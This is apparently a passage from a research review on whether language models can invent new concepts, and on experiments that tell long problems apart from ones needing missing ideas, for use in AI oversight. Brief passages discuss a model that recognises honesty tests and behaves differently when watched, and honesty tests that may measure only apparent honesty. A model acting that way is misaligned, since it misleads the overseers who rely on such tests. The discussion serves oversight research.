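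- *Deduction*: reading released memory can crash a program, and this program reads released memory, so it can crash.
- *Induction*: many programs that read released memory have crashed, so reading released memory probably causes crashes.
- *Abduction*: this program crashed, and reading released memory would explain that, so perhaps it reads released memory.

The abduction in this example selects from known explanations. Zahavy accepts that language models can do this, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. He denies that they can invent an explanation for which no wording exists yet. His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and the argument has six steps:

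1. Einstein could not have deduced the theory's axioms, because deduction starts from axioms.
2. He could not have found them by induction, because hardly any data conflicted with Newton's theory. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet.
3. So he must have found them by inventive abduction.
4. He did this by imagining a physical experience. A person in free fall does not feel any weight, so gravity and acceleration feel the same from the inside.
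5. Language models handle symbols and have no physical experience to draw on.
6. So language models can't invent axioms.

As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and run experiments, such as cutting an elevator's cable.

The second step treats data as useful only when it contradicts a prediction. Newton's theory contains two kinds of mass. One determines how hard an object is to accelerate, and the other how strongly gravity pulls on it. Zahavy himself recounts that experiments had shown the two to be equal to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory allowed for this equality but gave no reason for it, and Einstein turned it into a principle. So Einstein had plenty of data to explain, even though no prediction had failed.

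Newton's theory of gravity also conflicted with special relativity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A program that only corrects prediction errors would have had little to correct, but one that looks for contradictions between accepted theories could have found this one in the physics journals.

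Physicists have also formed concepts when there was no experience to imagine. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reviews eight episodes in the history of the Standard Model of particle physics and finds that in four of them, a mathematical argument came before any experiment. For example, one particle seemed to contain three identical quarks in the same state, which quantum theory forbids. Physicists therefore proposed that quarks have a further property, now called colour, in which the three could differ. Cases like this suggest that a system able to prove theorems about a theory might reach some new concepts without a body, although the paper adds that no known discovery system works with a formal theory in this way.

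Critics have also questioned whether Zahavy's "jump" is a single ability. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) agrees that it is right to ask where new rules come from, but finds that mathematicians don't get them all in the same way. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) points out that if models lack physical experience, the limitation comes from the kind of input they receive. It also mentions an exception that another critic, Farmer, has proposed, in which someone recognizes that two independently developed structures are the same. Recognizing this would not require a body, and it resembles combination more than invention.

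According to *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), Saldaña-Ulloa suspects that the part of discovery that can't be reduced to simpler operations is giving up an axiom. This fits special relativity well, where Einstein's main step was to drop the assumption that time is the same for everyone. Murphy takes a practical approach, in which a separate program weighs hypotheses by the evidence and prompts a language model for new ones when needed. The language model then only has to suggest the right axiom occasionally.

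The last step is also open to the objection that one historical case can show that a route to a discovery works, but not that it is the only one. Even if Einstein needed to imagine falling, somebody else might reach the same axioms another way.

Direct tests of abduction so far mostly concern the easier kind. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* describes a benchmark by Sun and Saparov in which models must find the simplest hypothesis that explains some observations. The models did reasonably well in simple artificial worlds and much worse in complex ones, which looks more like difficulty that grows with size than a missing ability. But the hypotheses used terms the models already had, so the benchmark does not test Zahavy's main claim.

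### Facts that appear only once

Neither a new truth nor a made-up falsehood appears in a language model's training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to estimate how much a model can discover.

They start with what they call *monofacts*, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose a training set has 1,000 documents with one fact each, and 200 of the facts appear only once. I. J. Good's 1953 method, which built on an idea of Turing's, estimates the chance that the next document contains an unseen fact at about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. If new facts keep turning up, there are probably many more to find. A model whose probabilities match the world should therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen.

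Earlier work by Kalai and Vempala used the same reasoning to explain why models make things up. They assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, practically the whole 20% would go to falsehoods, and discovery would be almost impossible. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a *frontier*, a set of unseen statements that the data makes plausible without settling. If each frontier statement has a chance between *α* and *β* of being true, then

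*α*(1 − *ρ*)(*μ* − *ε*) ≤ probability of a discovery ≤ *β*(*μ* + *ε*)

Here *μ* is the share of monofacts, *ε* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and *ρ* is the share of the probability for unseen statements that falls outside the frontier. The formula leaves out terms that are small when the dataset is large and true statements are rare. With *μ* = 0.2, *ε* = 0.05, *α* = 0.1, *β* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.5, between 0.75% and 7.5% of the model's statements would be discoveries.

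The number of errors a model makes per discovery depends on how likely statements at the frontier are to be true. If each has a 20% chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, four false statements for each discovery. A supervisor has to identify the false ones.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory with two open models. In one task, a model received a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal with its composition removed, and had to name the exact material. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a database, and the test materials first appeared in a September 2025 copy. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose set of elements appeared only once, and the models found more new materials when this share was higher. The same happened in a second task, where the models proposed single changes to DNA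 sequences.

The trend remained when the number of different sets of elements stayed constant, so variety alone does not explain it. It disappeared when the model trained on the same data three or five times, which made its probabilities less accurate. More reasoning time increased the number of discoveries at every level without changing the trend. Rare DNA examples helped with materials only when the training data also included examples of materials, so the models did not acquire a general ability to make discoveries.

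These were discoveries in the sense that the answers were new to the models, but the answers were new combinations of familiar chemical elements, written in a familiar notation. The theory starts with a fixed set of possible statements and concerns which unseen ones are true. "The two clocks disagree about which event came first, and both are right" was hardly a candidate in the physics of 1900. Neither this theory nor the extrapolation theorems cover concepts that change which statements make sense.

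### Changes of description

Relativity, a favourite example in these debates, may not be typical of research. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses a language model to classify 1,547 prize-winning contributions to science since 1731, based on their official prize citations. It found that 45% of them, and 65% of those in physics, changed the way scientists described their subject rather than adding facts or instruments. These figures are rough, and none of the paper's claims depend on them. They probably overstate the need for new concepts, because a "change of description" can also mean borrowing the language of another field. Prize committees also favour unusual work, so the share of everyday research that leaves the description unchanged is presumably much higher than the 55% among prize-winning contributions.

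The same paper tested whether a language model can recognize one kind of conceptual change. In a *reinterpretation*, a new theory makes the same predictions as an old one but assumes less, as special relativity does compared with Lorentz's aether theory. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model five pairs of theories, three historical and two invented, and asked it to identify the reinterpretation in each. One version of the test used the real names. The other two replaced every name with a neutral label, and one of these also removed the figures showing how well each theory fitted the data.

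| Pair | Real names | Neutral labels, with figures | Neutral labels, no figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity and Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals and twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy and grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All pairs | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With neutral labels, the model did well only on relativity, where the characteristic square root in the formulas identifies the theory. On the other pairs, it was right in 17 of 48 trials with the figures and 20 of 48 without them, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. It seems to have recalled which theory was accepted instead of comparing the two.

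This is a warning for anyone using famous discoveries to test how well a model judges research. But the experiment was small, repeating five pairs twelve times each, which is far less informative than testing 60 different pairs. It also used only one model, which was much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics can test today's largest models without restricting their training text, because nobody has solved them yet. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of open problems. Epoch AI has compiled a set of 68 problems that were still open. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts followed in October.

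It can be hard to establish that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" only meant that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Mossel argues more generally in *The Refutability Gap* that nobody can verify the novelty of an AI system's findings when outsiders can't search its training data. Experts may think a proof is new when it follows an argument from a forgotten thesis.

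One of the clearest results concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It is about maps whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs. Take the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). The table of its derivatives is

| | Change in *x* | Change in *y* |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | 2*y* |
| Second output | 0 | 1 |

Its determinant is 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1 at every point. A map whose determinant is never zero can be undone near each point. This map can be undone everywhere, by the polynomial map that sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a constant other than zero can be undone everywhere by another polynomial map.

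Uzunoglu and colleagues note that in July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. To check it, we compute nine derivatives, confirm that their determinant is a nonzero constant, and find two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map can't be undone. A computer algebra program can confirm all this in moments. The two-variable case remains open.

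The counterexample consists of three polynomials and contains no new concept, so mathematicians in 1939 could have written it down and checked it by hand. But people had looked for a counterexample for decades, and finding one may have required an idea about where to look. In terms of conceptual jump size, the polynomials show that the solution had a low probability under the methods people had tried, but we can't tell from them whether Claude Fable 5 had a better idea or searched more.

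Longer proofs reveal more of their ideas, but they can still be hard to classify. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, a computer checked nearly 2,000 cases using a method that others had largely developed, so the proof was mostly growth of existing ideas. The case of fifth-degree equations is less clear. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula in roots can solve them, without having the general concept of a group. A few years later, Évariste Galois used groups to determine which particular equations such formulas can solve. Abel's result therefore didn't require the concept of a group, though nearly every student now learns the result through it.

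So if an AI proof uses only known methods, the problem didn't need a new concept. A proof full of new definitions wouldn't show that the problem needed them, because there might be a proof of similar length without them. It is too early to assess most of OpenAI's October manuscripts this way, because mathematicians first have to establish which are correct.

### Judging a result without the concept behind it

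A supervisor only has to judge discoveries, not make them. If it could always judge a result without the concept that led to it, missing concepts would be a problem only for the model it supervises.

To check the Jacobian counterexample, the judge needs to know what a derivative and a determinant are, but not what idea guided the search. Machine-checked proofs can also be verified without understanding the ideas behind them, even when they introduce new concepts. For example, a program can check Cook's proofs of the pigeonhole principle line by line without any information about what the new variables describe.

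The judge does need to understand the concepts in the theorem's statement, at least to confirm that the checked version matches the written one. Hansen's team disputes that the two match for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. If a theorem is about a newly defined object, the judge has to understand the definition to know whether the theorem matters. Otherwise, a model could define the object so that the theorem is trivial.

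The strength of a claim about what an experiment implies, by contrast, depends on the alternative explanations. In 1887, Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, although ordinary aether theory predicted that they would. George FitzGerald suggested in 1889 that objects moving through the aether contract by just enough to hide the effect. Suppose a judge knows only these two explanations and considers the ordinary theory four times as likely before the experiment. Suppose also that the ordinary theory gives the observed result 5% of the time, through some error, and contraction always gives it. The weights after the experiment are 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 for the ordinary theory and 1 × 1 = 1 for contraction.

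A second judge also considers the possibility that there is no aether, gives it the same initial weight as contraction, and agrees that it would always produce the result. The two judges then reach these conclusions:

| Explanation | Judge with two explanations | Judge with three explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Aether, and objects keep their length | 17% | 9% |
| Aether, and moving objects contract | 83% | 45% |
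| No aether | Not considered | 45% |

Both judges have the same data and calculate correctly, but the first is almost twice as confident in contraction, only for lack of a concept. More experiments of the same kind would make that judge still more confident. A valid proof, by contrast, stays valid whatever anyone thinks of later.

Tests that software can run don't solve this problem by themselves, because someone has to decide what to test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an extreme example. A simplified description of a physical system is supposed to predict its own future without help from the full description. A description that represents every state of the system by zero does this perfectly, since zero always follows zero. It passed the usual test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contains no information about any of them. It always failed a further test,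 which checked whether the description preserves quantities that the researchers had chosen beforehand. The software could run that test only because people already knew which quantities mattered.

In another experiment from the same paper, a language model proposed mathematical terms to explain a pattern in some data. The true pattern was a multiple of sin 3*x*. In each run, the automatic filter accepted two to five of the model's eight proposals because they explained enough of the data, but none of them was sin 3*x*.

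A judge who doesn't understand a new concept can sometimes still test the theory that uses it, if the theory makes a prediction that others don't. General relativity predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 seconds of arc, about twice as much as Newton's theory implied. Astronomers could measure this during the eclipse of 1919 whether or not they understood curved space. Explaining the concept to the judges was much less effective. The committee for the Nobel Prize in Physics had Einstein's papers and years to study them, but when it awarded him the 1921 prize, it singled out his work on the photoelectric effect in the citation and did not mention relativity.

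Suppose researchers test a small AI model a thousand times, never catch it deceiving anyone, and conclude that a larger model trained in the same way will be honest. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of inference hard to supervise. A reviewer can check the code, the statistics and the thousand results. But the results would look the same if the model had recognized the tests, and a reviewer who had never thought of that would be too confident, like the judge with only two explanations. Honesty and test recognition predict different behaviour outside the tests, but the difference may appear only once the larger model is in use, and the reviewer is supposed to judge the inference before then.

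## How to test which kind of difficulty a problem has

A model may fail on a problem because the problem is too long or because it needs an idea the model lacks, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Changing the problem or the model in a controlled way can help separate these explanations. Researchers can divide the problem into steps, give a hint, remove a concept from the training data, extend a curve from easier problems, compare different solvers, or examine the model's internal activity. Most of these tests require someone who already knows the right answer.

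### Four tiers of contest problems

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried steps and hints on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). This contest for strong high-school students has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The problems need little beyond high-school mathematics, so a model is unlikely to fail for lack of specialist knowledge.

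They sorted the problems into four tiers by how often models solved them in eight attempts. In the table, the base model is Qwen2.5-32B, S1.1 is the same model after fine-tuning on about 1,000 worked solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model from early 2025.

| Tier | Problems | Rule for the tier | Base model | S1.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | Base model succeeds more than half the time | 71.9% | 100% | 100% |
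| Medium | 10 | Models like S1.1 succeed more than half the time | 13.8% | 91.3% | 98.8% |
| Hard | 12 | All remaining problems | 1.0% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| Extremely hard | 4 | Accuracy below 10% across models | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |

Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 of R1's solutions, from any branch of mathematics, was enough for a model to master the medium tier. On the hard tier, accuracy kept rising with more solutions but levelled off at about 65%. On the extremely hard tier, even a model trained on about a million solutions scored zero. Sun, Zhou and colleagues conclude that this tier poses "a fundamentally different challenge" and that solving its problems depends on unconventional strategies.

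A score of zero doesn't establish a difference in kind, because a model can also score zero when problems are just longer. If a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about 1% of the time. Given eight attempts at each of four such problems, it has a 69% chance of failing every attempt.

### Multiplying the success rates of the steps

If a problem is hard only because it has many steps, the chance of solving it should roughly equal the product of the chances of getting each step right. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time should solve the whole problem about 35% of the time. To test this, a researcher turns each step into a separate question, supplies the correct results from the earlier steps, and compares the product of the model's success rates on these questions with its success rate on the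 whole problem.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues did this for two problems in the hard tier. Their problem 1 (they count from 0 and don't follow the contest's numbering) concerns a triangle with sides of 5, 9 and 10 whose corners lie on a circle. The tangents to the circle at two of the corners meet at a point, and the task is to find how much of the line from that point to the third corner lies inside the circle. The researchers gave the four steps to three 32-billion-parameter models, with eight attempts at each.

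| | LIMO | S1.1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the third corner's coordinates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the circle's centre and radius | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Find where the tangents meet | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Find the length | 25% | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Product of the four | 19.1% | 32.8% | 87.5% |
| Success on the whole problem | 12.5% | 37.5% | 75% |

The products are close to the observed rates, as we would expect if the difficulty came from the steps alone. But each observed rate comes from only eight attempts. The 12.5% rate is one success, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%, and the 75% rate is six successes, which is compatible with 35% to 97%. The test could therefore have missed a large difference between the product and the true rate.

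LIMO would get through the first three steps 77% of the time, then usually fail on the fourth. If the product of the steps' success rates matches the success rate on the whole problem, the steps account for the failures. But the fourth step could be hard because it is long or because it needs an idea, and a researcher would have to divide it further to find out which.

The other problem concerns a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. LIMO never calculated the volume correctly in eight attempts, so the product was zero, yet it solved the whole problem once. It may have guessed or used a method that didn't require the volume.

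A high product with almost no success on the whole problem would suggest that the model can carry out the steps but can't find them. One of the extremely hard problems seems to fit this pattern. Each corner of a regular octagon is red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was red. Of the 256 colourings, 93 have three or fewer blue corners, and a suitable rotation exists for all of these. With five or more blue corners, none exists, because there are too few red positions. With exactly four, 22 colourings work, so the probability is 115/256.

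When the researchers asked R1 only about the case with four blue corners, it got 22. It also correctly stated that the smaller cases always work. On the full problem, it usually used another method and failed. Dividing a problem into steps gives away the plan, which is what R1 had failed to find here.

The product can also be wrong for reasons other than missing ideas. A model can do better than the product predicts if it corrects its own mistakes, or worse if it makes mistakes more often in long solutions.

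### Supplying the missing idea

In a hint test, the researcher tells the solver the idea it may be missing. A jump from near zero to frequent success suggests that the solver needed the idea and could use it once told. The idea may still have been in the training data, just as people who already know about chessboards can need a hint to colour the grid before they solve the domino puzzle.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues gave R1 hints on three of the extremely hard problems. On the octagon problem, R1 tended to divide the cases by angle of rotation. Many colourings work for several angles, so this method requires a long correction for double counting. A hint to choose the cases that need the least calculation didn't work, nor did a warning about the correction, but a hint to divide the cases by the arrangement of the blue corners did.

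When asked to list possible ways of dividing the cases, R1 included dividing them by the number of blue corners. When asked which way would simplify the calculation most, it chose a different one. So R1 could generate this option but failed to identify it as the most useful.

Hints can also give away part of the answer. In the second problem, the model must count how often two zigzag curves cross. One curve crosses the unit square 16 times and the other 24 times, which gives 384 crossings, and there is one more near a corner. R1 reached 384 in its reasoning but rejected the number as impossible. One helpful hint was that the answer was probably larger than it might think, and another was that there were two crossings at the corner. Success after hints like these doesn't show that the model has understood the geometry.

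The third problem is to count the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon can form. People usually draw two grids of lines, which contain 51 and 54 rectangles. Rotating the polygon produces three copies of each grid, so the total is 3 × (51 + 54) = 315. R1 could count the rectangles in both grids when the researchers described them separately, and it could list the polygon's symmetries. But no hint worked, even an instruction to analyse two types of grid and multiply the sum by three. R1 often used much of its reasoning to try to verify the symmetry. It could only read text, while people can see the symmetry in a drawing. A hint may therefore fail because the solver can't use the idea in the form given.

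OMEGA uses this polygon problem as a larger version of one about an octagon, but Sun, Zhou and colleagues place it in a tier that they consider different in kind. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a model trained on octagon problems has already encountered the method, while R1 had to find it.

A hint often leads to more reasoning, so a fair test also needs attempts with more reasoning but no hint. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly check and revise its own solutions to nine AIME problems that it could not solve by majority vote. The model had failed one of these problems in all 128 of its original attempts. After 80 rounds of revision, with no hint or further training, about 25% of its solutions to that problem were right, enough to win the vote. If the researchers had given the model a hint at the start,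 they might have credited the hint with the improvement.

### Later results on the hardest tier

No problem-by-problem scores for the leading models of 2026 on the extremely hard tier appear to be public. The best evidence on these problems comes from the small 2025 model that Liu and colleagues studied, which was trained on outputs from a newer version of R1. The octagon isn't among the nine problems it failed to solve by majority vote, but the model solved the 12-sided polygon in only 0.6% of attempts and never solved the problem with two curves. Revising its solutions didn't help with either.

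The leading models of 2026 have probably gone further. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that they have saturated the easier final-answer contests on MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs and whose contestants are largely students who did well on the AIME. It would be surprising if such a model still failed on all four problems.

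But success on them would be weak evidence of a new ability, because solutions have been online since 2024. An AI agent in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) answered the question about the 12-sided polygon by finding a source on the web. Models can also remember answers. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found that a Claude Sonnet model answered two problems from the 2025 AIME correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few for any reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the same-numbered problems in the 2026 contest.

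Allowing more attempts doesn't resolve this. With 4,096 attempts per problem, two small models in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reached the right answer at least once on 24 and 25 of the 30 problems from 2024. But 4,096 random guesses from 0 to 999 would include any given answer 98% of the time. The paper notes that a right answer can come from wrong reasoning.

The problems may well be "different in kind" if that means more fine-tuning of the same sort would not have helped the models of early 2025. The evidence doesn't suggest that they need concepts missing from the pretraining data. They use high-school mathematics, R1 could already do important parts of all three, and a smaller model has since solved one of them. Some of the difficulty was calculation. STILL3, which could run Python programs, succeeded in 25% of its attempts on this tier, compared with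 9.4% for R1.

### Taking a concept out of training

A removal test deliberately leaves a concept out of a model's training data. For example, a researcher could delete everything about data races from a body of text, train a model on the rest, and ask it to review programs that contain data races. The researcher would train a second model on the full text to check that a model of this size can learn to find data races at all. To check whether having less data explains the result, the researcher would train a third model on the full text minus an equal amount of unrelated material.

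If the model without the concept still finds the data races, it can rebuild the concept from what remains. If it fails where the other two models succeed, it can't rebuild the concept at that size and with that amount of computing, though a larger model might.

The hardest part is deciding what to delete, because the result depends on that choice. If the researcher removes only the pages that contain the words "data race", many pages about locks will remain. Programmers use locks to stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, so a model could learn most of the concept from those pages. But if the researcher also deletes everything about locks and parallel programs, the model may lose the simpler ideas it would need to reinvent the concept.

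Existing experiments come close to withholding a single concept from all of a model's training data, but each falls short in a different way. Frozen-knowledge models lack every concept from after their cutoff, apart from leaks, so it is hard to trace a failure to any one missing concept. For the probes that had to recognize unfamiliar classes of software weakness, those classes were missing only from the labeled training examples. Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled all the pretraining text, but they withheld a setting for word problems rather than a mathematical idea.

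Training a finished model to forget a concept would take much less compute than pretraining a new one, but the model might stop mentioning the concept and still use it.

### Predicting the next level

A curve test uses easier problems to predict success on harder ones. Suppose a code reviewer finds 77% of bugs when it has to follow 5 function calls, 60% with 10 calls and 46% with 15. Each additional call multiplies its success rate by about 0.95, so we would predict 36% with 20 calls. If it finds about 36%, the harder bugs behave like longer versions of the easier ones, but if it finds only 5%, something besides the number of calls has changed.

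The prediction requires difficulty to be measured in units, such as the number of function calls. Competition levels from 1 to 5 are only ranks, so the step from 4 to 5 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

An unexpected fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a concept is missing. Transformers often score almost perfectly on inputs up to their training length, then collapse on longer ones, even though the rule stays the same. A model can also fail because its reasoning never reaches a conclusion. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model that scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on those from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. On the 2025 problems, its answers were right exactly when its reasoning reached a conclusion. Its score was lower because it failed to reach one on a larger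 share of problems.

A smooth curve can also be misleading. If one in twenty of the harder bugs needed a concept that the reviewer lacked, the reviewer's overall success rate would fall only from 36% to 34%. Few experiments would detect that difference, but a supervisor might care most about those bugs.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues instead plotted accuracy against the number of training solutions. Accuracy on the hard tier rose from 28% with 1,000 solutions to 52% with 10,000, while accuracy on the extremely hard tier stayed at or near zero. This is part of their case for a difference in kind. Yet accuracy on the hard tier was also zero with 100 solutions and only 3% with 200. Accuracy that stays near zero may still rise with more solutions, or it may rise only with another kind of training, such as the reinforcement learning that R1 received.

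Construction problems in mathematics would suit the curve test well. In these problems, the solver has to build the best mathematical object it can. *The Endless Exam* (2026) offers 14 families of them, and changing a parameter such as the dimension produces a new task. Software can measure the quality of each object, even when nobody knows the best possible one. But as with the pigeonhole principle, a better object in a higher dimension may require a new idea, so a fall in the curve could reflect both growth and a missing concept.

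### Comparing solvers

In a reversal test, a researcher looks for pairs of solvers like Ada and Ben, the code reviewers who each found the kind of bug that the other missed. To rule out chance, the researcher can check whether reversals found in half of the attempts recur in the other half. If they do, a single difficulty score for each problem, as in the simplest item response models, doesn't fit all the solvers.

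Sun, Zhou and colleagues found few reversals. Models that reliably solved problems in a higher tier generally solved those in the lower tiers too, which is why the researchers speak of a ladder. But all the public models they compared, except R1, came from the same base model, and several had trained on R1's solutions, so the scarcity of reversals is weak evidence that the problems are alike.

R1 did better than STILL3 on the hard tier, with 75 successes in 96 attempts against 70, but worse on the extremely hard tier, with 3 in 32 against 8. Gaps of this size could easily arise by chance, but being able to run programs may help more with some problems than with others.

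Comparing models with people could be more informative, because people are trained so differently from any model. The AIME arranges its problems roughly in order of difficulty for human contestants. In *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved only 7 of 48 AIME problems, and these were scattered through the list, not mostly at the easy end. Seven successes are too few for a firm conclusion, and datasets don't always keep the contest's order.

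Memorization can also cause reversals. A model that remembers the answer to one hard problem will appear to have an ability that other solvers lack. Testing on new problems would rule out memorization.

### Looking for new features inside the model

The remaining test examines the model's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something people can recognize, such as a topic or a type of phrase. If hard problems activate features that easy ones don't, the model may be using ideas that the easy problems didn't require.

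In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built such a dictionary, with 65,536 features, for a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1. They compared three sets of mathematics problems, ranging from an easier contest to olympiads. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the same features dominated at every level. The strongest had an activation of about 75 on easy problems, 73 on medium ones and 74 on hard ones.

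Cheng and colleagues examined only the 20 features that were most active overall, so this does not establish that hard problems use no new ideas. A mathematical idea might matter at one step of one solution without being among those 20. The most active features also seem to serve general purposes. When the researchers suppressed the three strongest, the model wrote badly formatted formulas and repeated itself.

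Masoomi and colleagues found that activations follow paths with more dimensions on harder problems. Their measure tracks how varied a solution is, whether or not its ideas are new. A long solution that moves among ten familiar topics could need more dimensions than a short one that uses a single unfamiliar idea.

Even a complete comparison of features would not always show whether a hard problem needs a new idea or is only longer. If the model fails without activating any new features, the problem may only have been longer, or it may have needed an idea that the model doesn't have and therefore can't activate. If the model succeeds without new features, it is more plausible that the problem was only longer, but confirming the success still requires the right answer.

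### Tasks that nobody can grade

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this last requirement is the central obstacle to relying on generalization. They distinguish the *true task*, which people want a model to do, from a *training proxy*, a related task that people can label reliably. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests.

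There is good reason to expect some transfer, because a model that predicts the outcomes well may have learned what makes models behave as they do, which would also help it design experiments. But if the existing tests measure how honest a model appears instead of how honest it is, a model could become excellent at predicting their outcomes without learning anything about hidden dishonesty. To find out which has happened, people would have to evaluate the model's experimental designs, which they can't do reliably. If they could, they could have trained the model to design experiments directly.

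Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could come to understand generalization so well that they can predict it without measuring it, or they could get better at evaluating the true task, for example through scalable oversight. The six tests might contribute to the understanding, but on an open problem they run into the same obstacle:

| Test | What somebody has to know | Use on an open problem |
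|---|---|---|
| Steps | How to divide the problem, and the right answers to the steps and the whole | Only for parts that people can check |
| Hint | The missing idea and the right answer | None, unless somebody already suspects the idea |
| Removal | Which concept to remove, and problems that need it | None |
| Curve | Right answers at the easier levels, and at the harder level to confirm the prediction | A prediction that nobody can confirm |
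| Reversal | Right answers, to mark every solver | Only to show that solvers disagree |
| Internal | Which features are active on easy problems | Possible, but blind to concepts that the model lacks |

Others are more optimistic and hope that reinforcement learning on an ever broader range of tasks, most of them checkable, will carry over to tasks that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues cite Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example of this view. Models already perform well on some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing.

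Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, even if they can't state their criteria, so developers have been able to train models on those judgments or have models criticize their own drafts. In their view, this explains the models' success at writing better than transfer from mathematics and code does. The reply weakens the evidence for the hope but doesn't show that the hope is false. A better test would be to leave an entire field of checkable work out of reinforcement learning and see whether performance there improves anyway. A clear improvement would support the hope, although people would still be measuring it on work they can check.

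### Two substitutes for an uncheckable task

Since researchers can't measure success on the true task, Bowkis and colleagues suggest experimenting on tasks that resemble it but have known answers.

One option is a task that only experts can check. Somebody who has never heard of data races could supervise a model that reviews code, while a specialist holds back the correct labels for grading. If the model finds races that its supervisor would have missed, it has gone beyond its labels. Only the supervisor's labels lack the concept, though, so the result would be weak evidence about concepts that specialists also lack. If the expert were a physicist from 1880, for example, the supervisor and the grader would both believe in the aether.

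The other option is to test a model on research completed after its training data ended. The questions were still open in that data, but researchers now have the answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that older, weaker models have earlier cutoffs, so more completed research is available for testing them. They would use it to compare training proxies and see which transfer best.

MathArena already does something similar by turning recent research papers into questions with a single final answer. A language model drafts the questions and checks, among other things, that the answers don't follow from earlier work. A team member also reviews them. Models must answer without web search. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best score on these questions was 74%, by GPT-5.5.

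However, a recently published problem isn't necessarily new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how AI systems produced proofs for several Erdős problems that were thought to be open. One of them, number 397, had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another was open but could be solved with known methods.

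Even when the problems are new, a high score could come entirely from questions that need no missing concept, because most research published in a given month probably combines or extends existing ideas. Asking only for a final answer also makes some questions easier than the research behind them. A model might calculate a few small cases and infer the right formula from the pattern, without finding the idea needed to prove it.

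A model that answers research questions well may still be bad at judging claims, which a supervisor often needs it to do. MathArena tests this judgment separately with false statements derived from recent papers, and *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models frequently claim to have proved them.

### From solved problems to open ones

Suppose a developer applies all six tests to 300 solved problems and finds no sign that any of them needs a concept missing from the pretraining data. If the open problems were a random sample from the same population, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of them need such a concept. But many of them are open because the methods that solved the 300 didn't work on them, so they aren't a random sample.

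Even if every test on checkable problems passes, relying on the result for uncheckable ones is itself an extrapolation. The checkable problems serve as the support, and the problems that oversight is meant for lie outside it. Like any extrapolation, this one needs an assumption, which is that whatever prevents people from checking a problem doesn't change the kind of difficulty it has.

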